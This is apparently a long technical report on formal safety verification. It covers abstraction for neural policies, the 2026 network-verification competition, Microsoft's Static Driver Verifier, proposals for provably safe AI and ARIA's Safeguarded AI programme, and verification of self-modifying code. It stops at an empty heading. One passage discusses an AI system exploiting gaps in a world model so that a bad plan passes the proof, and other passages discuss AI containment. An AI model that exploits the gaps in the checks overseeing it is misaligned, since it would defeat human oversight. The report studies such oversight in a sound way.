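*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a CEGAR loop, so the user no longer had to supply predicates. A false alarm can now also arise when the system can follow the abstract run only by taking an action that the network wouldn't select.

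The ideal new predicate would describe the boundary between the states where the network chooses the action and those where it doesn't. In the example with x and y, that predicate is "x > y". A real network's boundary can be very complicated, and Vinzent and colleagues left describing it exactly to future work. Their better method takes the state where the network didn't choose the action and another state in the same group where it did, and adds predicates that separate the two. If the network doesn't choose the action at x = 1, y = 1 but does at x = 3, y = 1, the new predicate is "x < 3". Like the grid for the water tanks, such predicates can describe a diagonal boundary only in small pieces. But the loop must eventually end, because the variables have finitely many values.

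The table gives the running times of this method on policies that ignored the cost of moves. The limit was 12 hours.

| Problem | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 blocks | 4.3 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 1.6 hours |
| 8 blocks | 8.1 hours | no result | no result |
| 8-puzzle | 4.7 minutes (unsafe) | 11.1 hours | 11.7 hours |

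Of the 27 policies in the experiment, the method proved 14 safe, found 6 unsafe and reached no verdict on 7. Vinzent and colleagues put the usual limit at around 80 predicates, although two of the proofs used more than 120. nuXmv, a general model checker given the same problems, didn't prove any policy safe, but on 3 of the 6 unsafe policies it found the error roughly 10 to 20 times as fast as the method did.

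Adding predicates makes each group of states smaller, so the solver's queries are easier because they cover the network's behaviour over a narrower range of inputs, but the number of abstract states grows exponentially. In a follow-up, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues look for predicates suited to the particular policy.

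The method also needs information that is often unavailable. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out that the user must have access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task. Block stacking has exact rules, but most settings where people want to use learned agents don't.

Some policies output a probability for each action instead of choosing one. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles these with interval abstraction. For each region of states, an optimisation program calculates the lowest and highest probability the network gives each action. If the range is too wide, the method splits the region. The model covers a fixed number of steps, so its bounds on the probability of failure apply only to runs of that length.

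### Making the network itself smaller

Another way to simplify the problem is to over-approximate the network. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) did this by merging neurons to produce a smaller network, in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. They considered a network with a single output that must never exceed some limit. If the smaller network's output is always at least as large as the original's, a proof that it stays within the limit also holds for the original.

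Merging two neurons can be unsafe, because raising one neuron's value may raise the output while raising the other's lowers it. Elboher and colleagues therefore first split each neuron into up to four copies, so that all of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. They then merge only copies of the same kind. The merged neuron's outgoing weights are the sums of the old ones. Its incoming weights are the larger or the smaller of the old ones, depending on the kind, as *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) explains.

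For example, let a and b be inputs between 0 and 1, and let the output be ReLU(a − b) + 2 × ReLU(2a − 3b). Raising either neuron's value raises the output, so we merge the two by taking the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adding the outgoing weights. The result, 3 × ReLU(2a − b), is never smaller than the original output. It is at most 6, so the original is too. But if the output must not exceed 5, the merged network gives a false alarm at a = 1, b = 0, where its output is 6 and the original's is 5. Refinement then splits the merged neuron back into two.

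Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and it made Marabou significantly faster in most cases. More recently, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar ranges of values to help produce proofs that another program can check.

### The 2026 network-verification competition

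The strongest current tools keep the network whole and calculate bounds on its neurons layer by layer. These bounds over-approximate the values the neurons can take, and splitting the problem into cases refines them. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. If we split the inputs into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, one neuron is 0 in each case and the bound falls to 1, which is exact. The tools use linear formulas instead of plain intervals and split on the neurons whose input sign matters most.

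*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 such tools from 11 teams. The 2025 edition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), had 8 teams. The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (about 94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

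The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the questions about that network allowed only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their designers had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. These transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

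A separate experiment in the report better shows how hard verification remains. Konstantin Kaulen took six image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to verify, and tested whether small changes to an image could change their answers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions (5%), and on 14% of those for the hardest network.

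Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool, with a bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples, gave 955 of these answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The true figures may be higher, because the organisers notice a false claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as the hardware competition already does.

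Most of these problems concern a single use of the network. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this step-wise verification, because it checks whether a policy picks an unsafe action in a given state and ignores what happens afterwards. The cersyve benchmark is closer to the safety proofs discussed earlier. Its networks represent inductive invariants for controlled physical systems, and the tool has to show that each invariant excludes the unsafe states and that the system never leaves it. The systems have two to six state variables, and the total time limit for the 12 problems was about 18 minutes.

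### Why good predicates are hard to find

For ordinary programs, many useful predicates come from the conditions in the program's text. A neural network has conditions too, since each ReLU neuron tests whether a sum is positive. But a large network has an enormous number of them, and no programmer chose them to express facts about the task.

A tool can use "neuron 512 is active" as a predicate, and splitting on neurons does something similar. However, there is no agreed way to interpret such a predicate as a fact about the world. A person who knows that a lock must be free can suggest a predicate about the lock, but has no comparable way to choose among neurons. Retraining the network may also give neuron 512 a different role, which would make the predicate useless.

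Some properties of a network's input are also hard to write as formulas. In block stacking, the network receives the position of each block, so "too many blocks are on the table" is easy to write as a formula. A camera image is a list of pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixels that means "there is a pedestrian ahead". Researchers therefore usually verify a substitute, such as the claim that changing each pixel of a test image by at most 1/255 doesn't change the network's answer. This is useful, but it covers only images very close to the ones they tested.

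Text needs a similar substitute. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, another network first converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. The benchmark's designers rewrote sentences in ways that should keep their meaning, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. Verification shows that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But the box may leave out other sentences with the same meaning, or include points that correspond to a different meaning or to no sentence at all.

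One way around this problem is to have a second network generate the images. In another benchmark, a generator produces a camera image from the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings, so predicates can refer to the distance. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and real cameras may produce others. Proposals to verify an AI system against a model of the whole world rely on a similar but much larger assumption, that the model covers everything the world might do.

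### Models built from observation

If nobody can derive a model from the system, they can try to estimate one from its behavior. AgentGuard, a framework that Roham Koohestani published in 2025, does this for AI agents. It observes an agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into events, and uses the events to build and update a Markov decision process. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the chance that the agent will fail.

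The resulting model looks like the ones in this section, but it isn't an over-approximation, because it can omit anything the agent hasn't yet done. If an agent deletes the wrong file in 1 run out of 1,000, there is a 61% chance that 500 observed runs will include no such deletion. A model built from those runs alone may contain no transition to that error, and a model checker would then correctly report that the model never reaches it.

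Statistics can partly solve this problem. If the error never occurs in 500 independent runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 0.6% per run. This bound assumes that future runs resemble the observed ones, which may not be true if users give the agent new kinds of tasks, if an attacker looks for the rare case, or if the agent's policy keeps changing.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors an agent and enforces security rules, some of which depend on unreliable components, such as a detector for personal information. The system uses the components' failure probabilities to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the agent breaks a rule, without assuming that the components fail independently. Suppose private data leaks only if two detectors both miss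 it, and they miss 1% and 2% of cases respectively. If their failures were independent, the chance of a leak would be 0.02%. But both may miss the same unusual cases, so the sound upper bound is 1%, fifty times as high. This bound still depends on the two failure rates being right for the data the agent actually handles.

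## What a proof leaves to its assumptions

The proof that the counter never reaches 7 holds for a real counter only if nothing else changes x. It is useful only if 7 is the value we need to avoid, and we can rely on it only if whoever checked it made no mistake. Proofs about larger systems depend on the same three assumptions: that the environment model allows everything that can happen around the system, that the property describes what people want, and that the checker is correct. The history of Static Driver Verifier (SDV), Microsoft's tool for checking Windows drivers, shows how each assumption can fail.

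### The harness and the stubs

A driver is a collection of functions, or entry points, that Windows calls when it needs something from the device, and these functions call Windows in turn. SLAM, the engine inside SDV, can analyse only a complete program, which a driver isn't, so SDV's developers wrote a simplified substitute for the rest of the operating system. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes the substitute's two layers. The upper layer, the harness, calls the driver's entry points. The lower layer consists of stubs that replace the Windows functions the driver calls.

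Most of SDV's rules can be checked on one entry point at a time. For these rules, the harness makes a single arbitrary choice of entry point, and the model checker explores every choice. Other rules concern sequences of calls, so the harness makes several choices in a row. With ten entry points and three choices, it covers all 1,000 sequences of three calls, but SDV will miss an error that appears only after a fourth call.

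A stub imitates what a Windows function can return. If the real function reports success or failure, the stub usually picks one arbitrarily, so the driver has to handle both. Ideally, every stub over-approximates the function it replaces.

Suppose a driver requests memory from Windows and writes to the address it receives. If Windows refuses the request, it returns a null address and the write crashes the machine. A stub that always grants the request leaves out every run in which Windows refuses, so SLAM could prove that the driver never writes to a null address. The proof would be valid for the driver together with the stub, but the real driver would still crash the machine when memory ran out.

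SDV's model included some shortcuts of this kind. For functions that create an object in memory, the stub returns one of a small set of objects prepared by the harness, although a real driver may hold many more at once. Another was SLAM's assumption about pointers from outside the driver, which made it miss real defects that Corral later found.

Stubs that allow too much are easier to correct than stubs that allow too little. If a stub returns an error code that the real function never returns, SDV may raise a false alarm, and a developer will probably complain. If it omits an error code that the real function can return, SDV may report a pass, and nobody has a reason to look at the stub again. When Ball and colleagues ran SDV's rules and environment model with a new engine, SLAM2, they found null-pointer errors in them that the old engine, SLAM1, had not revealed.

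### Writing and debugging the rules

When the SDV team was developing its first rules, a senior manager remarked, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." The team wrote the rules from what experts on the Windows driver interfaces told them. They tested each rule on drivers with deliberately inserted bugs, then ran it on real drivers and discussed the reported errors with the drivers' owners and the interface experts. These discussions often led the team to change the rule.

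In 2007 the team wrote guidelines for developing rules and gave the job of writing them to two software engineers with no background in verification. Summer interns later wrote rules too, and every intern wrote some that found real bugs. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in SDV 2.0. Engineers and interns wrote the rest or adapted them from earlier drafts. For one new driver interface, the team wrote the rules while the interface was still being designed. If a rule was awkward to express, the designers tried to change the interface.

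This process is good at finding rules that are too strict, because they raise false alarms. It can also find rules that miss the inserted bugs, but it can't find gaps that nobody thought to test.

The simplified spinlock rule, which requires a driver to acquire and release the lock in strict alternation, has two such gaps. It tracks only one lock, so a driver that acquires lock A and then releases lock B satisfies it. A more detailed version would track each lock separately. The other gap depends on the harness. If an entry point acquires the lock and returns without releasing it, a harness that makes only one call ends the run before anything breaks the rule. In Windows, the next entry point that needed the lock would wait for it forever. A harness that makes two calls would find the error.

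Intel had similar trouble, since incorrect specifications accounted for most of the bugs that its Core i7 proofs missed.

### False verification

A checker can also wrongly pass a program by excluding behaviour that the program really has. Ball and colleagues call this "false verification" and describe it as "a real but little acknowledged problem with verification tools".

In the counter example, the error x = 8 is reachable, and the predicates are "x is even" and "x = 8". The correct model has a step from "even, not 8" to "even, 8", because 6 leads to 8. SLAM adds constraints to its models to remove impossible steps. If a faulty constraint removed this step, the search would end after one abstract state and SLAM would report that the counter is safe.

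Ball and colleagues found the problem in SLAM1 by comparing it with SLAM2. SLAM1 passed 64 checks that SLAM2 couldn't finish, which is 2.5% of the passes SLAM1 reached through its refinement loop. Ball and colleagues attribute these passes to behaviour that SLAM1 excluded, though they considered it unrealistic to investigate each case. SLAM1 was also faster on the checks that both engines passed, taking 39,922 seconds to SLAM2's 65,800, and the researchers attribute this to the same fault.

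None of the 64 passes led to a confirmed defect, so some or all of those drivers may have been correct. There is firmer evidence of wrong passes from Yogi, Microsoft's other engine, which passed 8 checks on which SLAM2 found real defects. SLAM2 may also have wrongly passed two checks on which SLAM1 had reported defects classed as real. Ball and colleagues were still investigating those two.

### Checking the proof instead of the prover

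Comparing tools reveals an error only when the tools disagree. A better remedy is to make each tool supply evidence that a separate program can check.

The evidence for a reported error is a run, which the separate program follows step by step. A proof of safety can instead supply an inductive invariant, which a certificate checker tests with the three conditions from the beginning of this report. The faulty tool in the last example would have to submit "x is even and x ≠ 8" as its invariant. The checker would reject it because the step 6 → 8 leads from a state that satisfies this statement to one that doesn't. This test requires no information about predicates, refinement or the fault in the tool.

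The certificate checker normally uses a solver, which may also contain bugs, but the solver can supply evidence for its answers. If it finds that a set of inequalities is contradictory, it can list the multipliers it used to derive the contradiction, and checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Finding a proof may take a huge program many hours, but only the program that checks the proof has to be correct, and it can be small enough for people to verify by hand.

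The hardware competition requires this remedy on the single-bit safety track, and the software competition requires it in many but not all categories. The neural-network competition does not yet require it for proofs. One difficulty with software is that a witness checker for C also has to interpret pointers and overflow, so it is often a full verification tool itself.

Certificates protect only against errors in the checker. If SDV had produced a certificate for the driver that crashes when memory runs out, the certificate would have been valid, because it would have described the driver together with the faulty stub.

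### Extending proofs to AI systems in the world

Some researchers want to prove safety properties of AI systems that act in the physical world. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose lead author was David "davidad" Dalrymple. It argues that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. It also argues that developers of systems above some level of risk or capability should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe.

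The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In SDV, the harness and stubs serve as the world model, the rules are the specification, and SLAM is the verifier. Microsoft could compare its stubs with the Windows source code, but there is no source code for the world to compare a world model with.

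*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) set out an earlier plan with the same structure. The plan depended on his Model-Checking Feasibility Hypothesis, which is that it could become feasible to train AI policies whose performance a model checker can reliably bound, relative to the world model and the safety requirements. The checker would itself be formally verified. Powerful AI systems would guide its search, but they could affect only how long it took, not whether its answer was correct. Language models that propose invariants for a solver to check already work this way on small programs.

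The world model in this plan is a set of probability models, and a proof has to hold for all of them. The proof therefore holds for the real world if at least one model in the set describes it correctly. Interval abstraction applies the same idea to single steps.

davidad argued that if any of the plan's hypotheses were false, people would find out before deployment, so the result would be a flop and not a catastrophe. This is plausible for the model-checking hypothesis, because if it is false, no proof will appear. It is less convincing for the world model. A stub that leaves out a possible event leads to a pass, and so would a world model that leaves one out.

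### Whether a world model can be good enough

The most basic objection to such proposals is that a proof is about symbols, and science has no complete set of rules for how the physical world behaves. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar criticism of world models: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. He still wants verification to be one of several approaches, and he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing library for Python.

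davidad's answer is that a model can be good enough without being exact, provided it states its uncertainty. He says he used to make the same objection to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposals for provably beneficial AI, and later changed his mind.

The two water tanks from the previous section show what this answer can achieve. We assumed that each tank drains at a rate exactly equal to its depth, and proved that the lower tank never rises above 1. Suppose we know the rates only to within 10%. The total amount of water still can't exceed 2, so when the lower tank is at 1.1, the upper one is at 0.9 or less. Water then flows into the lower tank at no more than 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and out at no less than 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so the level can't rise further. The proof still holds, with a limit of 1.1 instead of 1. However, if someone empties a bucket of water into the tank, the proof fails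 whatever margin we allowed on the drainage rates, because the model doesn't include water added from outside.

An AI system might also look for such omissions. A commenter on davidad's post pointed out that anything capable of finding a policy that satisfies the theorem also puts adversarial pressure on the theorem. Driver developers have no reason to search SDV's stubs for missing cases, but a system optimising against a world model benefits from any gap that makes a bad plan look acceptable. davidad agreed that people would need to patch exploitable holes in the science, but his intuition was that there are few. Nobody has yet tested this on a world model of realistic size.

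### Which threats anyone can specify

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that machines for making DNA should come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that the DNA is safe for humans, and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Current simulations support his scepticism. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of an artificially simplified bacterial cell of about two billion atoms. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, and an infection can last for years. Scientists would also need to measure the body's starting state. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

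The best reply is that the property can be much narrower. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Proving this requires no model of the human body, because the claim is only about software that compares sequences with a list. But the list has to contain the dangerous sequences, and it won't contain a pathogen that someone has just designed. Narrowing the property makes the proof feasible by leaving more of the original question to whoever writes the property.

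Other threats may have no useful narrow version. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone, we would need to know who will read it and in what context, and to define "mislead" so that it covers a genuine photograph with a false caption. davidad accepted that people can't write down everything they value. He proposed instead to specify limits on some of the most important harms, and to have AI systems search for outcomes that meet the specification but people would reject. SDV's team debugged its rules in a similar way, but this search would not depend on someone thinking of each bug first.

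### Proving things about an AI system's products

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are too large to verify, since even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. This is a serious problem, because such a model is many times larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. He adds that tools which treat floating-point numbers as real numbers reach irrelevant conclusions, but this problem can be overcome, since Astrée allowed for rounding.

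davidad's more recent position avoids this objection. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he compares an unsafe AI system to uranium. People would keep it inside a containment vessel and have it produce software or small single-purpose networks, each with a proof. Only the products whose proofs pass the check would leave the vessel. The large network would need no proof, although the vessel would have to hold.

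This makes verification more realistic, but it covers less of what people want from AI. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. He also thinks an AI system that only answers questions will not stay harmless, because anyone can put it in a loop that asks for the best next action and carries it out. According to the interview notes, davidad estimates that 5 to 12% of GDP could eventually come from work on problems specified tightly enough for his method. Even if he is right, most economic activity would depend on AI systems without such proofs.

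Outsiders may also struggle to confirm that a proof applies to the system they are using. A buyer may be able to check a proof about a DNA synthesiser, but can't easily tell whether the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. With a chatbot on a company's server, the user can't inspect the system at all. Nora Ammann, who now directs the research programme that davidad founded, treats this as an unsolved problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026. She writes that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question, and suggests adapting methods from cryptography, secure hardware and supply-chain security.

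### What the research programme has changed

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Its original aim, set out in a thesis in early 2024, was to show AI doing valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers" that verify its actions.

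ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce languages that can "formally model and soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. A later version of ARIA's list marks 7 as closed and 15 as active. Their joint product, a document of several hundred pages, was due in September 2026. The programme has produced an early version of Kolm, a database of proofs intended to work with the proof assistant Lean.

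The rest of the plan has changed substantially. ARIA had reserved £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning side, but cancelled the award in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that he expected ordinary commercial models to soon acquire most of the necessary abilities. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools, then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. ARIA says that AI advanced faster than it had projected, which falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

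ARIA changed course mainly because AI progressed quickly and governments seemed unlikely to coordinate, so these changes don't show that such proofs are impossible. But the programme has moved towards software, where the environment is easiest to describe. For scientific models of the climate or epidemics, for example, Ammann suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, which would show that a model doesn't contradict itself but not that it matches the world. She also expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is developing ways for people to audit them. One planned safeguard is to monitor a system while it runs and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. This could reveal an event the model left out, but only after the event had begun.

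ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. Such proofs have historically taken too much work to apply to large systems, and ARIA is betting that AI can reduce the effort.

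A further round offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with the next deadline on 31 October 2026. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice, a separate "red team" will use AI tools to try to break into each product. Such attacks test the environment model as well as the code, because an attacker can do things the model doesn't include.

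## Programs that change their own code

The proofs described so far also assume that the code stays the same afterward. Many ordinary programs break this assumption. For example, a web browser translates scripts into machine code while a page is open, and an operating system can load new components without restarting. To verify such a program, we can either prove in advance that every change it can make is harmless or check each change before it takes effect.

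### Code as part of the state

A computer stores both instructions and data in memory, so we can model a self-modifying program by including its code in the state. Each step executes the instruction at the current position. If that instruction overwrites another one, later steps read the new version. The processor's rules for executing instructions never change, so the transition relation is fixed. The definitions of runs, invariants and over-approximations therefore still apply, as does the soundness argument.

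*LTL Model Checking of Concurrent Self Modifying Code* gives a machine-code example in which one instruction overwrites the two instructions at addresses 4 and 6, and the program then jumps back to address 4. The code it runs there doesn't appear as an instruction anywhere in the original listing, so an analysis of the listing would follow the wrong code.

Self-modification removes much of what keeps the finite model small. A Boolean program copies the original program's branches and loops, but code that can change has no fixed set of them to copy. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* notes that standard static analysis has the same problem because it works on the program's control-flow graph.

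Treating the processor as the program would restore a fixed structure: an endless loop that fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. But this loop is the same for every program, so it contains no information about the one we want to verify. SLAM can determine from a driver's source code that a release comes after an acquire. With the processor's loop, a verifier would have to derive that order from predicates about the contents of memory, and even 100 bytes of memory have 2^800 possible contents.

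Weakest preconditions also become more complicated. If the program may have overwritten the instruction that updates the counter x, the weakest precondition of "x = 7" needs a separate case for each instruction that could be there: x = 5 if it adds 2, x = 6 if it adds 1, and so on. A write through a pointer may change either a variable or an instruction.

### A counter that can rewrite its own step

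Suppose the counter has a second variable, c, which starts at 2. At each step, the program either adds c to x or replaces c with another integer. Here c stands for the part of the code that can change. The error is still x = 7.

If the program may set c to any integer, it can choose 7 and then add c to x, which reaches the error in two steps. The old proof fails because the formula "x is even, and x′ = x + c, and x′ is odd" is satisfiable with x = 0 and c = 7. Because the error is real, any sound model must allow x to become odd, and no choice of predicates can remove the alarm.

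Now suppose the program has an update check, a test that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect. The check accepts only even values of c. "x is even" is still not inductive by itself, since it allows x = 0 and c = 3. But "x and c are both even" is inductive, because it is true at the start, adding c to x preserves it, and the check ensures that replacing c does too. The counter therefore never reaches 7, no matter how often c changes or which even values it takes.

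This check rejects some harmless changes. If the program replaced 2 with 3 while x was 0, x would go through 3, 6 and 9 without reaching the error. A more permissive check could reject a new c only if adding it repeatedly to the current value of x would give exactly 7. The statement "adding c repeatedly to x never gives 7" is also an inductive invariant, because it is true at the start, adding c once doesn't make it false, and the check enforces it whenever c changes. The check is exact for this program because it rejects only changes that would lead to 7 if c then stayed the same, but Rice's theorem rules out an exact check for programs in general.

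A drawback of the exact check is that it can prevent the program from going back to an earlier value of c, which the parity check always allows. Suppose the program changes c from its original value of 2 to 3 and takes one step, so x is 3. The exact check must then reject a change back to 2, because x would go from 3 to 5 to 7.

Both proofs require every change to c to pass through the check. If a stray pointer could overwrite c directly, neither invariant would hold.

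### Covering every change in advance

In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (2010), Myreen credits Gerth with the first method for verifying self-modifying code. Gerth's method, proposed in 1991, treats all code as data. Gerth used it to verify a few small programs in a toy machine language but questioned whether it would work on larger ones.

Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg published a more realistic method in 2007. It extends Hoare logic, in which each proof shows that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. They describe a program as a collection of code blocks that may overlap and need not all be in memory at once. The proof must show that each block is in memory when the program starts to run it.

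They used the proof assistant Coq to verify many small programs for two kinds of processor, including some programs that generate code as they run. The proofs show that each program gives the right result if it finishes, but not that it finishes (partial correctness). People have to write such proofs largely by hand, which Myreen considers workable for small examples but very labour-intensive for larger ones.

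Later work automated part of this. *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code* describes an abstract interpretation analyser that its developers proved correct in Coq. It automatically extracts memory safety properties from machine code, and they ran it on several of the 2007 examples. Memory safety is a weaker property than correctness, but a user doesn't have to write a new proof for each program.

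### A verified just-in-time compiler

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates a program into machine code while the program is running. Browsers use one to run scripts, and most Java implementations have one. Myreen verified two small JIT compilers for a simple bytecode language with eight instructions. The first translates the whole program before running it. The second translates each part when the program first needs it, and modifies its own output as it does so.

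In the second compiler, every branch in the machine code begins as a call to the code generator. When the program reaches one of these calls, the generator translates the instructions at the branch's destination, unless it has already done so. It then overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translation. The machine code in memory therefore depends on which branches the program has taken so far.

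Myreen's proof uses an invariant that relates the machine code to the original bytecode. Part of the invariant requires every branch in memory to be either a call to the generator with the right destination or a direct jump to a correct translation. Replacing such a call with such a jump preserves the invariant, so the proof doesn't need to list the many versions of the code that can arise.

It also has to deal with the instruction cache, where a processor keeps copies of instructions. After a program overwrites an instruction, the processor may still run the old copy. The 2007 work did not cover this problem. Myreen's model lets the cache reload any set of addresses before each step, even all of memory, which no real cache could do. This over-approximates the behaviour of real caches, so the proof covers them without describing how any particular one works. He relies on only one kind of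 jump to clear out old copies.

The final theorem is that if any bytecode program reaches its stop instruction, and there is enough memory for the translation, the JIT compiler also finishes with the same result. This is stronger than a safety property because it establishes both termination and the right answer.

Myreen described the code generator as mathematical functions. An existing tool automatically turned these into machine code and proved that the code computes them. He proved by hand that the functions write the correct instructions into memory. The project needed 4,488 new lines of proof scripts and automation, in addition to 8,182 lines from earlier work. The version that modifies its own output took 2,550 of the new lines, about twice as many as the 1,231 for the version that translates everything first.

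This approach works because the bytecode never changes. The compiler can replace machine code only with other machine code for the same bytecode, so Myreen could state in advance what every change must preserve. It would be much harder to state this for a program that rewrites itself to do something new.

Proofs about more general changes are still at an early stage. *Smocq* (Buzzetti, 2026) extends an existing tool for verifying machine code to programs that change parts of their own instructions. It includes a full proof for a toy program but only a proof sketch for a realistic hot patcher, a program that repairs other software while that software is running.

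### Code that arrives with a proof

If we can't describe all the possible changes in advance, we can check each one as it arrives. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula described in 1997, the supplier must send a proof that the code obeys the receiver's safety rules. The receiver runs the code only if a small program confirms the proof. For the counter, the supplier could propose c = 1,000 and send the number 500 as the proof. The receiver checks that 500 × 2 = 1,000 and accepts the change.

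This is the same idea as the certificates in the verification competitions, applied when a computer loads new code. If someone alters the code in transit, either the proof no longer fits and the receiver rejects the code, or the altered code still obeys the rules. According to Myreen, research in this area has aimed to establish safety properties automatically, while his own proofs cover full correctness and took more manual work.

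### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux has an update check that large computing centres use every day. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or monitor performance. Before a program is loaded, the eBPF verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and terminates. Users don't supply a proof, so the verifier has to find one itself.

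The verifier does this by abstract interpretation. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains how the verifier describes the possible values of each of the program's 11 registers. For each register, it keeps a signed and an unsigned interval for all 64 bits, another two for the lower 32 bits, and a pattern that marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown. For example, the pattern 01x0 means the value is 4 or 6.

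The verifier updates these descriptions at each instruction. If a register lies between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new interval is 12 to 16. If a register lies between 5 and 15 and the program takes a branch for values above 10, the interval becomes 11 to 15. The bit pattern can also show that a number is even, because its last bit is 0, so the verifier could follow the parity argument for the counter.

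The set of reachable values may be smaller than these descriptions allow. Suppose a register lies between 10 and 14 and has the pattern 1x0x, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both. But the verifier combines the two descriptions by comparing their outer limits and their leading bits, so it narrows the interval only to between 10 and 13. It would therefore reject a program that is safe for 12 and 13 but not for 10.

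Another kind of false alarm occurs on branches that the program can never take. In an example from Vishwanathan and colleagues, a register has the interval 0 to 15, but its bit pattern shows that it is exactly 15. The program then branches if the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier used only the interval, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the interval to 0 to 10. It combined this with the bit pattern to get an impossible interval, from 15 to 10, then reset the register to "any value" and continued. With so little information left, it could reject the program because of code that would never run.

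Problems of this kind persisted for more than three years. In one case, Cilium, a system that controls network traffic between containers, could not load valid programs after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster lost connectivity. The verifier can also reject a program because exploring impossible branches uses up the number of instructions the verifier is allowed to examine.

Vishwanathan and colleagues solve the problem by testing whether the descriptions have any value in common. To compare an interval with a bit pattern, the test checks whether the interval's lowest value fits the pattern. If it doesn't, the test finds the next value that does and checks whether it is still inside the interval. If no value fits all the descriptions, the program can't take the branch, so the verifier can skip it. The test adds 1.48% to the verifier's work on average, and Linux has adopted the operation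 that finds the next value.

### Errors in the check itself

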